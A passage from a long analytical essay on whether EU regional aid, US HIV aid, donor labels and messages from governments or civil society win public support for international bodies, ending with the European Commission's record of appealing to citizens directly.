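Here *a* is a constant, and *f* is a smooth line or curve describing how support usually changes as regional income rises. The number of interest, *b*, is the jump in support at the cutoff. If aid makes no difference, *b* should be close to zero.

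The method assumes that regions cannot manipulate their figures to qualify for the money, and that nothing else that affects opinion changes abruptly at the cutoff. The results apply mainly to regions near the cutoff, so they are weak evidence about the very poorest places.

*Paying Off Populism* (Gold and Lehr, 2025) calculates that regions with the higher status received an average of €1,351 per person in 2014–2020, compared with €299 elsewhere. Among regions close to the cutoff for that status, the gap is smaller, at about €500 per person over a seven-year funding period, or roughly €70 a year.

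### Gains across Europe

Across Europe, the aid seems to make people less hostile to the EU. Gold and Lehr examined European Parliament elections between 1999 and 2019 in up to 27 countries. They estimate that the higher rate of aid cut the vote for far-right parties by 2 to 3 percentage points, or 15 to 20 per cent of those parties' usual share. It had no clear effect on the vote for far-left parties.

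They then looked at regions that lost money. When ten mostly poorer countries joined the EU in 2004, the average income in the EU fell. Some western regions therefore rose above the 75 per cent line without becoming richer, and lost their higher status from 2007. By 2009 the far-right vote had risen about 1 point more there than in similar regions that kept the status, and by 2014 nearly 2 points more. The effect may have grown because the EU withdrew the aid gradually. Any goodwill the aid had produced seems to have lasted only as long as the aid did, as one would expect of Easton's specific support.

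Voting against the far right doesn't necessarily mean supporting the EU, so Gold and Lehr also used the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. About a quarter of respondents had a negative view of the EU. The aid reduced that share by about 5 percentage points and raised the share who thought their country benefited from membership by about the same amount. The share with a positive view rose much less. Gold and Lehr cite a 2021 study by Borin, Macchi and Mancini, which similarly found that EU transfers strengthened support for European integration and reduced support for anti-EU parties.

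Gold and Lehr's survey results show that the aid raised trust in national governments as well as in the EU. Trust in national governments started low and had the largest relative increase. There is also some evidence that parties in national government gained votes. Gold and Lehr think the aid restored trust in the political system generally, since it did not make people more optimistic about the economy. If so, an international body that provides benefits to win public support against a government could make that government more popular too.

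### Who becomes more favourable?

In the largest study of the question, *A False Promise for the Left Behind*, Lang and Lattmann (2026) find a bigger average effect but doubt that it reaches the most discontented people. They combined Eurobarometer surveys of more than 1.4 million people from 1990 to 2024, though their comparison at the 75 per cent line uses only the surveys up to 2019. They classified regions as above or below the line using the income figures that the European Commission had at the time, because statisticians have since revised many of them. They estimate that the higher rate of aid raised support for the EU by 7 or 8 percentage points.

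The effect varied widely by occupation. Support rose by 14 to 16 points among managers and by 16 to 22 points among business owners, depending on how close to the line a region had to be to be included. The estimates were 1 and 7 points among unskilled factory workers, and 2 and 3 points among people outside the labour force. These smaller estimates were not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them.

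Lang and Lattmann explain the pattern by how the EU distributes the money. Most of it goes to firms and public agencies that apply for it, and large, productive firms are better at applying. Within a firm, managers prepare the application and run the project, so they know where the money came from. A machine operator hired as a result may not know that a grant paid for the job. In other EU surveys of about 80,000 people, managers and business owners were more likely than people outside the labour force to say that they had benefited personally, even after the researchers accounted for differences in who had heard of the aid.

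Lang and Lattmann conclude that the aid reduces discontent only among people with senior jobs, high incomes and a good education. The word "only" is too strong for this evidence. The effect on unskilled workers might be zero, but the estimate of 7 points is close to the average for everyone. The difference between managers and people outside the labour force is statistically significant, but the difference between managers and unskilled workers is not. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers also showed the smallest effect of any group, despite their high status. Lang and Lattmann suggest that professionals already liked the EU so much that their support had little room to grow.

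The evidence on income comes from a separate experiment with about 2,000 people in Germany in July 2025. Some read about EU regional aid and saw a picture of a sign at an EU-funded project, while a control group saw nothing. On average the information did not change people's opinion of the EU, but trust in the EU rose among managers, graduates and the top fifth of respondents by income. One person who saw the information wrote that they owed their current job to EU funding, while another dismissed it all as lies.

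No group in the German experiment became more favourable to further European integration, or even to the aid policy. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, which makes the results on trust more credible. But they tested many groups and three outcomes, so a few positive results could still be luck. Germany receives relatively little EU aid per person, and the effect might be larger in countries that receive more.

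If Lang and Lattmann are broadly right, EU funding raises support most among people who already favored the EU. Managers and business owners support the EU more than average in almost every region. An international body in a dispute with an elected government would need to persuade a much wider group of voters.

### No jump at the Welsh border

Crescenzi and colleagues looked for the same kind of jump at a regional boundary in Wales. The line that separates West Wales and the Valleys from East Wales dates from 1998 and exists only for EU funding. West Wales and the Valleys received about €2 billion in each seven-year period, while East Wales received about €300 million. Places near the line were otherwise similar in unemployment, education and types of jobs. If EU money won votes, the share voting to remain in the EU should have been higher just inside the region that got more of it.

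Crescenzi and colleagues compared votes in electoral wards (small local districts) and found no clear difference between the two sides. Their estimates range from a Remain vote about 3 points lower on the better-funded side to one about 1 point higher, and all are compatible with no effect. They decided against making the same comparison for Cornwall because most of the money there went to places far from the border with Devon, and few wards lay close to it.

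The result changed when Crescenzi and colleagues took jobs into account. Among wards within 10 kilometres of the line, a one-point fall in unemployment between 2001 and 2011 was associated with a Remain vote about 1.8 points higher on the better-funded side, but only about 0.5 points higher on the other. They conclude that money cannot win support for the EU but that new local opportunities can.

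That interpretation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the money alone made little difference. Several of the job results only just reach the loosest usual standard of statistical significance. Crescenzi and colleagues also cannot show that EU projects caused unemployment to fall. A ward might have gained jobs for some other reason, and the people who moved there to take them might already have favoured the EU. The link between jobs and Remain votes was much stronger in wards with many graduates, which fits Lang and Lattmann's finding that educated people respond most.

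### Do people notice the money?

Voters are unlikely to credit the EU for spending they don't know about. In *Why regional spending does not affect support for the European Union*, Ward, Tilley and Hobolt (2025) used project documents to work out where each EU-funded project across Wales spent its money in 2014–2020. They then matched the projects to a survey of 1,054 Welsh adults, first questioned in March 2021, to measure how much the EU had spent within 2 kilometres of each person's neighbourhood.

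People who lived near more spending were no more likely to have voted Remain. They were also no more likely to have changed their minds since the referendum, or to feel strongly about being a Remainer. When Ward and colleagues asked whether the local area had received EU money in recent years, the answers were as follows:

- 60 per cent did not know.
- 8 per cent said that it had not.
- 24 per cent said that it had, but could not correctly name a project.
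- 8 per cent said that it had and correctly named one.

The researchers marked answers generously, giving credit for "road improvements" if the EU had helped to pay for any road improvement nearby. People were only a little more likely to name a project where the EU had spent more. For an otherwise average person, the chance rose from 3 per cent where the EU had spent no structural funds to 12 per cent where it had spent £3 million.

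People's existing opinions made a bigger difference. Remainers were more likely than Leavers to name a real project, but also more likely to say there had been spending and then fail to identify any. Ward and colleagues questioned many of the same people again in 2022 and 2023 and found no evidence that knowing about a project turned people into Remainers. But Remainers did become more likely to say they knew of one. Liking the EU seems to lead people to notice or imagine its spending more than the spending leads them to like the EU.

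Surveys that ask people whether they have benefited call for caution. The European Commission's *Citizens´ awareness and perception of EU Regional policy* reports that in spring 2025 about 40 per cent of EU citizens were aware of EU-funded projects, and that 79 per cent of those thought the projects had a positive impact on their area. In Wales, three-quarters of the people who said there had been local spending could not name a project correctly. If the same is true elsewhere, far fewer than 40 per cent of EU citizens could say what the EU has paid for near them. Those who think well of the projects may already have thought well of the EU.

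National governments have this problem too. The British government replaced EU regional aid with its own "Levelling Up" funds at the end of 2021 and publicised them widely, but only about 5 per cent of the Welsh respondents could name a local project.

Ward and colleagues did not have a natural experiment, so other differences between neighbourhoods could have hidden a real effect. They also left out projects they could not tie to a particular place, such as online training open to everyone in Wales. Someone who found work through such a project might well be grateful to the EU, but the study would not have counted it as spending in their area.

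### A medical programme that patients could see

People's reactions to a road junction with an EU sign beside it are a poor guide to how they would react to a life-saving treatment. The closest medical evidence concerns the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), through which the United States has paid for HIV prevention and treatment in other countries since 2003. *Doing Well by Doing Good* (2014), by Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood, used a survey of many countries to test whether this aid had improved people's opinion of the United States.

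A simple comparison would have been misleading here too, because the United States might give more aid to countries where it is already popular. Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood therefore used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects how much aid a country gets but has no other connection with what its people think of the donor. They chose the size of the country's HIV problem. Two countries might start out equally friendly to the United States, but one has a much worse epidemic and therefore receives much more HIV aid. If its people come to like the United States more, the aid is the likely reason.

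The study found that the aid substantially improved opinion of the United States. This result depends on the assumption that an HIV epidemic affects people's view of the United States only through the aid it attracts. The assumption is plausible but hard to prove, since the worst epidemics are concentrated in southern and eastern Africa, where people may have other reasons for liking or disliking the United States.

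Goldsmith, Horiuchi and Wood think aid can improve a donor's image if it is "targeted, sustained, effective, and visible". Most EU regional aid has few of these qualities. The EU spreads it over thousands of projects of many kinds, and hardly anyone in Wales could name one. HIV treatment, by contrast, targets a single disease and continues for life. Patients who were dying and are now well can see that it works, and so can their families and neighbours.

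Who receives a benefit may also affect how the rest of the public feels about it. Radojičić (2024), in *The Clash of the Policies*, argues that the EU's regional funds increase support for European integration while its farm subsidies reduce it. These subsidies go to a small group, are complicated to administer and favour a few recipients. A new medicine that only the rich could get might cause similar resentment, even if it worked very well.

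An international body could not easily repeat PEPFAR's success, because PEPFAR's provider was a state. People already had opinions about the United States and could connect the medicine with it. They also did not have to accept American authority in return. PEPFAR generally worked with the governments of the countries it helped, so patients did not have to choose between their own leaders and the people who supplied their medicine.

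### Why the studies disagree

Some findings on EU aid conflict less than they seem to. Crescenzi and colleagues' estimate for wards within 10 kilometres of the Welsh border has a margin of error of more than 3 percentage points in either direction, so the aid could have raised the Remain vote by 2 or 3 points without their detecting it. An effect of that size would be similar to the fall in the far-right vote that Gold and Lehr found. But the Welsh results are hard to reconcile with a gain as large as the 7 or 8 points that Lang and Lattmann estimate for Europe as a whole.

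Lang and Lattmann, however, measured whether people told an interviewer they were favourable to the EU, which they could say without giving anything up. In the referendum, voters had to weigh the EU's help for their region against everything else they cared about. Someone could think the EU had done some good in Wales and still vote to leave because of immigration. For a body that needs voters to defend it, the referendum is probably the more realistic test.

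Britain may also have been an unusually difficult place for the EU to win gratitude. Researchers disagree about how visible the aid was. Ward and colleagues chose Wales partly because the economic benefits of membership were a major theme of the Remain campaign, and they expected people there to be especially aware of EU money. Crescenzi and colleagues say that the campaign barely mentioned regional aid. Both could be right, since a campaign can emphasize trade and jobs without discussing regional aid projects.

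The size of the areas being compared also matters. If EU aid improves the economy or the mood of a whole region, everyone there may become a little more favourable to the EU, wherever the projects are. Comparing regions could detect this, but comparing neighbourhoods within the same region would miss most of it. If people learn about the aid mainly at work, as Lang and Lattmann suggest, spending near their homes is the wrong thing to measure.

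There are also reasons to doubt the largest estimates. An extra €70 or so per person each year, most of which goes to firms and public agencies, seems unlikely to change the minds of seven or eight people in every hundred. Something other than funding may also change at the 75 per cent line. In *Counterfactual Impact Evaluation of Cohesion Policy 2014-2020*, Daminger, Huber and Nowotny (2026) found signs that other relevant characteristics of regions also shifted at the funding thresholds in 2014-2020. This does not invalidate results from earlier decades, but it weakens the method's assumption that only funding changes at the threshold.

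The disagreement about education may result from how researchers count people with no strong opinion. Gold and Lehr found that the aid reduced negative views of the EU more among people with less education than among the highly educated, while Lang and Lattmann found the opposite pattern for support. Both could be correct, because Lang and Lattmann put neutral and hostile people in the same category, so their measure misses anyone who goes from disliking the EU to being indifferent. The aid may have made less educated people less hostile without making them supporters. This would help a body that only needs to avoid opposition, but indifferent people are unlikely to defend it.

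Finally, these studies measure the effect of money, which does not always bring a benefit. Daminger and colleagues could not establish that the aid of 2014–2020 made regions grow faster. Lang and Lattmann note that studies of regional aid often find modest economic gains that disappear when the funding stops. Where the aid changed little in people's lives, their lack of gratitude is not evidence of how they would respond to a larger improvement. The better results in Welsh wards where unemployment fell, and the much clearer case of HIV treatment, suggest that people can become more favourable to a provider when the improvement is large enough to notice.

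## Who gets the credit, and whose word do people believe?

HIV patients who received American medicine could see that it worked and connect it with a country they already knew. People often can't make that connection with an international body, because its help usually reaches them through national ministries, local clinics and private firms, and few people know what such bodies do.

Suppose an international body pays for a malaria vaccine in a country where the disease kills many small children. The health ministry buys the doses, and a nurse in a village clinic injects them. One mother takes her daughter for the vaccine:

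| Stage | What happens | What the mother sees |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | The body sends money to the ministry | Nothing |
| Purchase | The ministry signs a contract with a drug company | The health minister on television, welcoming the first shipment |
| Delivery | Ministry drivers take the doses to the clinic | Perhaps a van with the ministry's emblem |
| Injection | The nurse vaccinates the girl | A nurse she knows, and a card with the ministry's name on it |
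| Protection | The girl does not catch malaria | A healthy child, much as before |

The body acts only at the first stage, which the mother cannot see. She has good reason to thank the nurse, and perhaps the minister. She may not even notice the benefit, because she can't tell whether her daughter would have caught malaria without the vaccine. A drug that cures people who are already ill wins more gratitude.

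The mother will learn about the body mostly from other people. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) point out in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book, that citizens have little personal experience of international bodies and learn about them mainly from what politicians, campaigners and other prominent people say in the media. The body will get credit only if someone tells the mother who paid and she believes them.

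### Do labels tell people who paid?

Donors often put their logos on the things they pay for. *Foreign Aid, Foreign Policy, and Domestic Government Legitimacy* (Dietrich, Mahmud and Winters 2015) tested whether this works, using a network of health clinics in Bangladesh that the United States had helped fund since 1997. Starting in September 2014, interviewers showed 2,294 people a one-minute video about the clinics' care for pregnant women. About half saw the clinics' own logo on the screen, and the others saw the logo of USAID, the American aid agency, with the words "From the American People" in Bangla.

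The interviewers then asked where the clinics got most of their money. The share who named the United States was 11 per cent without the American label and 24 per cent with it, but 69 per cent of those who saw the label still said they did not know. Near the end of the interview, only 5 per cent of the people who had seen the USAID logo mentioned the agency when asked which logo they had seen.

The label had more effect on people who were familiar with the clinics. Among those who had used them, or whose relatives or close friends had, it raised the share naming the United States from 26 to 40 per cent. Among people who had completed secondary school, it raised the share from 21 to 44 per cent. People who cannot read a logo, or don't realise that it shows who paid, learn little from it. When the researchers approached people in the street near some of the clinics, they could not say what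 the logo on the building meant, but they worked out that the money must be American once someone read the slogan aloud.

Only 3 per cent of people credited the Bangladeshi government with paying for the clinics, with or without the American label. Most did not know who had paid.

Learning who paid changed opinions only slightly. After asking about the funding, the interviewers told the people who had seen the American label how much the United States had given. On a scale from −1 to 1, this group rated American influence on Bangladesh at 0.84 on average, compared with 0.80 in the other group. Opinion was already so favourable that it had little room to improve.

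The information had no clear effect on how keen people were to trade with the United States or to have American officers command Bangladeshi peacekeepers, though there was plenty of room for change on both questions. Only 2 or 3 per cent wanted American command, so people can like a donor and know what it has given without wanting it to command their troops.

### Does a foreign label weaken trust in the government?

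In Bangladesh, learning that American money supported the clinics did not noticeably change people's confidence in the national government, even though a foreign logo on a clinic might embarrass a government by showing that it can't pay for its own health service. Confidence in local government rose, mainly among people with a connection to the clinics, whose confidence was 0.26 points higher on a three-point scale. Dietrich and colleagues think these people gave their local officials credit for attracting the money. The interviewers had also asked this group why the United States was helping and whether Bangladesh should accept the help, and those questions may account for some of the effect.

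Other studies also suggest that foreign aid does little harm to a government's standing with its people. Dietrich and Winters (2015), in *Foreign Aid and Government Legitimacy*, found no sign that people in India thought less of their government after learning that foreigners had funded an HIV/AIDS programme. Winters, Dietrich and Mahmud, in *Aiding the Virtuous Circle*, found evidence that people in Bangladesh took foreign aid as a sign of their government's competence. The effect was particularly large among people who thought corruption was widespread.

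These results should make governments more willing to accept labels. They are less encouraging for a body in a dispute with a government, because officials may gain from the body's work even when people know who paid for it, as with EU regional aid.

### How officials claim credit and shift blame

Officials can benefit from projects they did not fund or arrange. Dietrich and colleagues describe a field experiment by Raymond Guiteras and Mushfiq Mobarak in rural Bangladesh, in which subsidies for building sanitation facilities made people more supportive of their local government. Support fell back to its original level after the researchers told people that a non-governmental organisation had provided the subsidies and that the local government had played no part in obtaining them. In the Philippines, Cesi Cruz and Christina Schneider found that local officials gained votes from a project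 funded by the World Bank and carried out by the central government.

In the sanitation experiment, people learned both who had paid and that their officials had done nothing. In the clinic experiment, they learned only who had paid, and confidence in local government rose. A label naming the donor is therefore unlikely to stop officials from taking credit, because they can still say they brought the donor in.

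Governments in the EU can claim credit for the EU's work or blame it when things go wrong. Hunter (2024) argues in *Credit Claiming in the European Union* that their choice depends on what will help them at elections. For example, a minister might present an EU-funded hospital as the government's achievement, then blame Brussels for an unpopular budget cut.

Voters often cannot check such claims. In *Blaming Europe* (2014), Hobolt and Tilley studied how citizens divide responsibility between the EU and their own governments, and how politicians and the media try to shift the blame. According to reviewers, Hobolt and Tilley found that people can divide responsibility correctly when they have good information. But such information about particular policies is scarce, and without it people rely on what they already think of the EU.

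Blame may also do more lasting damage to the EU than to a national government, because voters cannot replace the EU's leaders in the same way. Hobolt and Tilley argue that this lack of accountability has increased distrust of the EU's institutions.

Similar biases affect how people judge different levels of government within one country. In a survey experiment about the health service in Scotland and Wales, León and Orriols found that party loyalty was the strongest bias in how people divided responsibility between regional and central authorities, though national identity also mattered.

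### Whose news do people accept?

Hobolt, Tilley and Wittrock (2011), in *Listening to the Government*, tested whether people respond differently to the same news from national and European officials. In the summer of 2009, 222 people from the Oxford area read realistic news stories about the British economy and the health service. Some read good news and others bad, attributed either to British ministers or to European commissioners. Participants then rated how responsible the British government and the EU were for each subject, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (fully).

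When the news came from British ministers, people interpreted it in favour of the side they already liked. The estimates for the economy show the pattern:

| Reader | Who is responsible? | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong supporter of the government | British government | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Strong opponent of the government | British government | 6.2 | 7.6 |
| Strong supporter of the EU | EU | 5.0 | 3.5 |
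| Strong opponent of the EU | EU | 3.9 | 4.9 |

When the same good news came from European commissioners, it had no clear effect on how much credit any of these groups gave the EU, including its supporters.

Hobolt and colleagues suggest that people find elected ministers more credible because voters can punish them for lying. They accept that participants may instead have thought British ministers knew more about Britain. Only about 100 people read the stories from each source, so the estimates are rough. The participants were also much better educated than the British public, and Britain was more hostile to the EU than most member states.

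If the result holds more widely, an international body can't count on its own announcements to win it credit, even from people who like it. In the vaccine example, the health minister could help by naming the body on television, but that would mean sharing the credit.

### Can praise raise confidence in an international body?

*Elite Communication and the Popular Legitimacy of International Organizations*, by Dellmuth and Tallberg, reports a much larger experiment that measured confidence instead of responsibility. It used answers from 9,673 people in Germany, Britain and the United States, collected online by YouGov in January 2015. The experiment covered the UN, the IMF, the WTO, the EU (in Germany and Britain only) and the North American Free Trade Agreement, or NAFTA (in the United States only).

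Most participants read one sentence about a body and then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 10. The sentence had twelve versions, which combined:

- **Three speakers:** civil society organisations (such as charities and campaign groups), the participant's own government, or the body itself.
- **Two subjects:** how democratic the body is, or how well it tries to solve problems.
- **Two tones:** praise or criticism.

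In one version, for example, most civil society organisations praised the UN for being highly democratic. In another, the UN admitted to doing a very bad job. A control group rated each body without reading a message. Compared with that group, confidence changed as follows:

| Speaker | Effect of praise | Effect of criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Civil society organisations | +0.356 | −0.235 |
| National government | +0.283 | −0.243 |
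| The body itself | +0.084 (not significant) | −0.351 |
| All speakers together | +0.240 | −0.277 |

Praise from civil society organisations raised average confidence by 0.356 points. Dellmuth and Tallberg found no clear difference between the persuasiveness of these organisations and that of governments. They had expected governments to be less persuasive, because governments help run the international bodies being rated and have their own interests in them.

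Messages about democracy affected confidence as much as messages about problem-solving. Praise for either raised it by 0.240, and criticism of either lowered it by just under 0.28. This supports the earlier finding that good results have no special advantage over good procedures.

Dellmuth and Tallberg also conclude that criticism has a stronger effect than praise, but their evidence for this is weak. The two overall effects differ by only 0.037 points, and each has a margin of error of about 0.14. The difference comes entirely from what the bodies said about themselves. When civil society organisations or governments spoke, praise had a slightly larger effect than criticism.

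Critics may still have an advantage when a body is already controversial. Criticism lowered confidence in the EU by 0.239 points, while praise had no clear effect. Neither had a clear effect on confidence in NAFTA, though far fewer people answered questions about it. Dellmuth and Tallberg suggest that years of public argument had left people with firmer opinions of both bodies.

Government criticism clearly lowered confidence in the bodies only among people who identified with a governing party, and it had more effect on people who trusted the government more. It lowered confidence by 0.427 points in Germany but hardly at all in the United States. A popular government could therefore do much more harm than an unpopular one to a body it is in dispute with.

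### What one sentence can and cannot show

Participants read randomly assigned messages, as in the earlier experiment on good news about international bodies, so the messages very probably caused the differences in confidence. But participants again gave their ratings right after reading one sentence, so the results cannot show how long the effect lasts.

The experiment also made the messages unusually easy to accept, because each one began "As you may know", which invited people to treat it as an established fact. Dellmuth and Tallberg call for research on competing messages and longer periods, and for experiments outside surveys.

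Higher confidence may not change how people vote. The five bodies were well known, and the participants lived in three rich democracies, so the results may not hold for a new body or in poorer countries.

### Why bodies struggle to praise themselves

International bodies put much effort into persuading people that their authority is rightful, which researchers call self-legitimation. In *The origins of legitimation strategies in international organizations*, Lenz and Söderbaum (2023) define this to include changes to a body's institutions and behaviour as well as its public statements. A body might publish a report on the lives it has saved, give patients' groups seats on a committee, or open its meetings to the public. Lenz and Söderbaum find such efforts in many kinds of international body, including those with little authority.

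Self-praise had a weak effect in Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment, which suggests that an organisation's statements about itself achieve little on their own. People have reason to discount them, because every organisation wants to look good. The exception was Britain, where self-praise raised confidence by 0.289 points, though the gain was clear only for the UN.

People were much more willing to believe an organisation that criticised itself, and the criticism lowered their confidence in it by 0.351 points. But few real organisations would admit, as those in the experiment did, that they are highly undemocratic or do a very bad job. An organisation that admitted one mistake and explained how it would fix it might lose much less confidence, or even gain some.

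Self-legitimation may be more useful for answering critics than for winning new support. Ghassim's *Effects of Self-Legitimation and Delegitimation on Public Attitudes toward International Organizations* tested this in a worldwide survey experiment. Attacks by governments and protesters reduced support for some organizations, though only to a limited extent. An organization's own statements and reforms did not raise support by themselves, but they generally cancelled out the effect of these attacks. An organization in a dispute with a government may therefore be able to keep the support it has.

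People also judge a body by what it says about itself. Lenz and Söderbaum cite Mercosur, a South American trade bloc that claimed to protect democracy in its member states. When it admitted Venezuela, which was not democratic, critics accused it of hypocrisy. Lenz and Söderbaum also argue that criticism of a body's procedures may be less effective if the body bases its claim to legitimacy on results. Such a body would presumably suffer more from poor results.

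An international body could also lose support by advertising its power. In May 2019, Dellmuth and Tallberg asked Germans and Americans to choose between imaginary bodies whose features varied at random (*Effects of Institutional Legitimation in International Organizations on Popular Legitimacy*, 2022). People had less confidence in bodies with extensive authority over their member states than in bodies with limited authority. Procedures and performance had larger effects, so good results might make up for the loss. Working on public health evidently doesn't win over every public, since Germans had less confidence in a body that worked on it than in one that worked on peace and security.

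### How could the body get credit for the vaccine?

The cheapest change would be to put the body's name on the vaccination card. If the mothers reacted like the people in the Bangladeshi clinic experiment, about 240 in 1,000 would name the body as the funder, instead of 110. A short sentence in the local language would probably work better than a logo. The nurse could also read it aloud, since people near the clinics understood the American slogan once they heard it. But the minister could still claim to have secured the vaccine for the country.

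The body could make its role more obvious by opening its own clinics. The mother would then meet its staff and see its name over the door, and officials would find it harder to claim they had provided the vaccine. But if her daughter had a bad reaction, she would also know whom to blame. Separate clinics would cost more, and the body would still need the government's permission to import the vaccine and employ medical staff.

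Independent doctors could also tell patients why they trust the vaccine and who paid for it. Civil society organisations were persuasive in Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment, and doctors might be too, although the experiment did not test them. Their endorsement would be more convincing if the body had not paid them for it. They would also be more convincing about the vaccine's safety than about whether the body should be able to overrule a government, since they have no special knowledge of that.

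The minister's public thanks might do more than any of these, because people respond to news from their own government. While relations were good, the minister might share the credit, particularly if the body made that a condition of its funding. In a dispute, the minister would have strong reason to stop. The ministry also prints the vaccination cards and employs the nurse, so it could remove the body's name from the cards and tell her not to mention it.

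## What has the European Commission gained by addressing citizens directly?

The European Commission has the same difficulty as the body that paid for the vaccine, because national ministries and local councils carry out most of what it funds and decides. It has tried to reach citizens directly for more than fifty years. It has probably tried more ways of doing this than any other international body, so its record is good evidence of how much public support can help an organisation when governments disagree with it.

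### Would loyalty follow results?

David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, made the classic case for the optimistic view in *A Working Peace System* (1943). He wanted states to hand practical tasks, such as running railways or controlling disease, to international agencies designed around each task. He argued that people would come to value the agencies that met their needs, without first having to give up their national identity, and that countries sharing many such agencies would have little reason to fight.

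The American political scientist Ernst Haas looked for a similar process in the European Coal and Steel Community, the six-country forerunner of the EU. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he defined political integration as a process in which political actors "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new center". He expected that cooperation on coal and steel would cause problems that only cooperation in other fields could solve, and that the groups that gained from it would press for more. But his theory dealt mainly with party leaders, trade unions and business associations, and much less with ordinary citizens.

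An early test came in 1965, when the Commission's president, Walter Hallstein, proposed to give the Community its own revenue and to give the European Parliament more control over spending. Hallstein announced the plan to the Parliament, which citizens did not yet elect, before governments had received it. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, objected and kept French ministers away from Community meetings for about seven months.

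French farmers stood to gain a great deal from the common farm policy that the dispute had stalled, and their main union urged them to vote against de Gaulle in the presidential election that December. De Gaulle fell short of a majority in the first round but won the runoff. France returned to negotiations in January 1966.

The farmers behaved much as Haas would have predicted, and their votes may have hastened France's return. But France came back on terms that suited de Gaulle. The other governments dropped Hallstein's plan and agreed to try to avoid outvoting a country on matters very important to it. Hallstein left office the following year. Haas later conceded that his theory did not allow for a leader like de Gaulle.

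### From quiet acceptance to opposition

In the early decades of European integration, the public mildly approved of it or did not care, and left it to governments. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks call this a "permissive consensus" in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009). They write that a "constraining dissensus" replaced it after governments agreed the Maastricht Treaty in 1991, which created the EU and planned the single currency. Voters now had opinions about Europe, many of them hostile, and governments had to consider them before making agreements.

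Hooghe and Marks attribute the change to identity. As the EU took on more of what national governments did, people who thought of themselves only as Danish or French began to see it as a threat, and right-wing populist parties gave them a way to vote against it. Better economic results would not necessarily win these voters over, because they objected to who governed them.

Voters expressed this opposition in referendums. In June 1992, 50.7 per cent of Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, and it could not take effect until Denmark had obtained exemptions and voted again. In 2005 the French and the Dutch rejected a proposed EU constitution, which never came into force. Governments later put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, on which only Ireland held a referendum.

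Public opinion has more power to stop the EU from gaining authority than to give it any, because a treaty change needs every country's agreement and opponents can block it by winning in just one. In 1992, a narrow majority of voters in Denmark, a country of about 5 million people, was able to hold up a treaty among twelve countries. Had they narrowly approved it, the treaty would still have needed the agreement of the other eleven.

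### Polls, flags and signs

The Commission began the Eurobarometer surveys in 1974. It can use the results to find out what people want and to tell governments that the public agrees with a proposal. Martin Höpner and Bojan Jurczyk argue in *How the Eurobarometer Blurs the Line between Research and Propaganda* (2015) that some of the questions steer people towards answers that favour integration. For example, the Commission might ask whether countries should cooperate on a serious problem but not mention the cost or the loss of national control. Even when a survey is well worded, a minister who dislikes the result can ignore it or commission another poll.

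In the 1980s the Commission and national governments tried to make people feel more European. In 1984 national leaders set up a committee on a "People's Europe" under the Italian politician Pietro Adonnino. Its ideas helped bring about the EU's use of the blue flag with twelve stars, its anthem and more student exchanges. The Maastricht Treaty later gave EU citizens the right to vote in local elections wherever in the EU they lived.

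Governments accepted the practical benefits more readily than the symbols of statehood. The failed constitution would have included the flag and anthem, but governments left them out of the Lisbon Treaty. The flag is still in use, and sixteen countries signed a declaration supporting it, but the Commission has not gained any new powers from people's familiarity with it.

Student exchanges have also had less effect on opinion than their popularity suggests. In *Why Educational Exchange Programmes Miss Their Mark* (2012), Theresa Kuhn argues that exchanges mostly reach university students, who are already likely to feel European. Kristine Mitchell found in 2015 that students who went abroad on Erasmus, the EU's exchange scheme, came to identify more with Europe. Both findings can be right, but a scheme for students will win over the rest of the population only slowly.

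Funding signs could reach many more people. Under the 2021–2027 rules, anyone who receives regional aid must display the EU emblem and state that the EU helped to pay, and larger projects need a lasting plaque or billboard. The authority managing the money can take back up to 3 per cent of a grant if the recipient does not comply. That authority is usually national or regional, so the Commission depends on governments even to enforce its own publicity. The signs in Wales evidently did little, since hardly anyone there could name a local project.

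### What happened when citizens asked for something

After the French and Dutch referendums of 2005, the Commission put more effort into listening to citizens. From 2012, commissioners travelled to towns across Europe for "citizens' dialogues", where they answered questions from the public. People could challenge a commissioner in person, but no decisions were made at these meetings.

The European Citizens' Initiative, which also began in 2012, has limited legal force. If at least a million people from seven or more countries sign a request for an EU law, the Commission must reply and give its reasons, but it does not have to propose the law.

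The Conference on the Future of Europe, which the Commission, the Parliament and the governments ran jointly in 2021–22, was more ambitious. It brought together 800 randomly chosen citizens in four panels. Panel members then worked with politicians on 49 proposals, some of which would have required new treaties.

The outcomes of five popular requests were as follows:

| What people asked for | Support | What happened |
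|---|---|---|
| Better access to clean drinking water | About 1.7 million signatures | The EU adopted a stronger drinking water law in 2020 |
| No EU money for work that destroys human embryos | About 1.7 million signatures | The Commission refused to propose a law |
| An end to cages on farms | About 1.4 million signatures | The Commission promised a proposal by the end of 2023 and missed its deadline |
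| An end to changing the clocks twice a year | 84 per cent of 4.6 million replies to an online consultation | The Commission and the Parliament backed it in 2018–19, but governments did not agree a position |
| Fewer national vetoes | A proposal of the Conference on the Future of Europe | Thirteen governments opposed any hasty move to change the treaties |

In two of these cases, the Commission itself was the obstacle. The organisers of the embryo petition took the Commission to court and lost, because the judges accepted that a million signatures do not oblige it to act. The Commission seems to treat public support more as a reason to do something it already favours than as an instruction.

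The proposal to end seasonal clock changes is a better test of whether governments give way to public support for a Commission policy. Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, told German television in August 2018 that people wanted to end the clock changes and would get their wish. The Commission then proposed ending them in 2019. Governments worried that neighbouring countries would choose different times, and dropped the matter.

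Governments had some reason to doubt that the consultation reflected public opinion. Anyone could answer it, about two-thirds of the replies came from Germany, and the 4.6 million respondents were less than 1 per cent of the EU's population. Still, the change would have been a small concession, and governments felt no need to make it. If the Commission could not use public support to settle when clocks change, it could hardly expect to use it to take over taxation or defence.

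National governments also resisted the Conference on the Future of Europe on a more important subject, revising the EU treaties. Thirteen of them published their objection on 9 May 2022, the day the Conference ended. The European Parliament has since called for a convention to revise the treaties, but national leaders decide whether to hold one, and any revision would need every country's approval.

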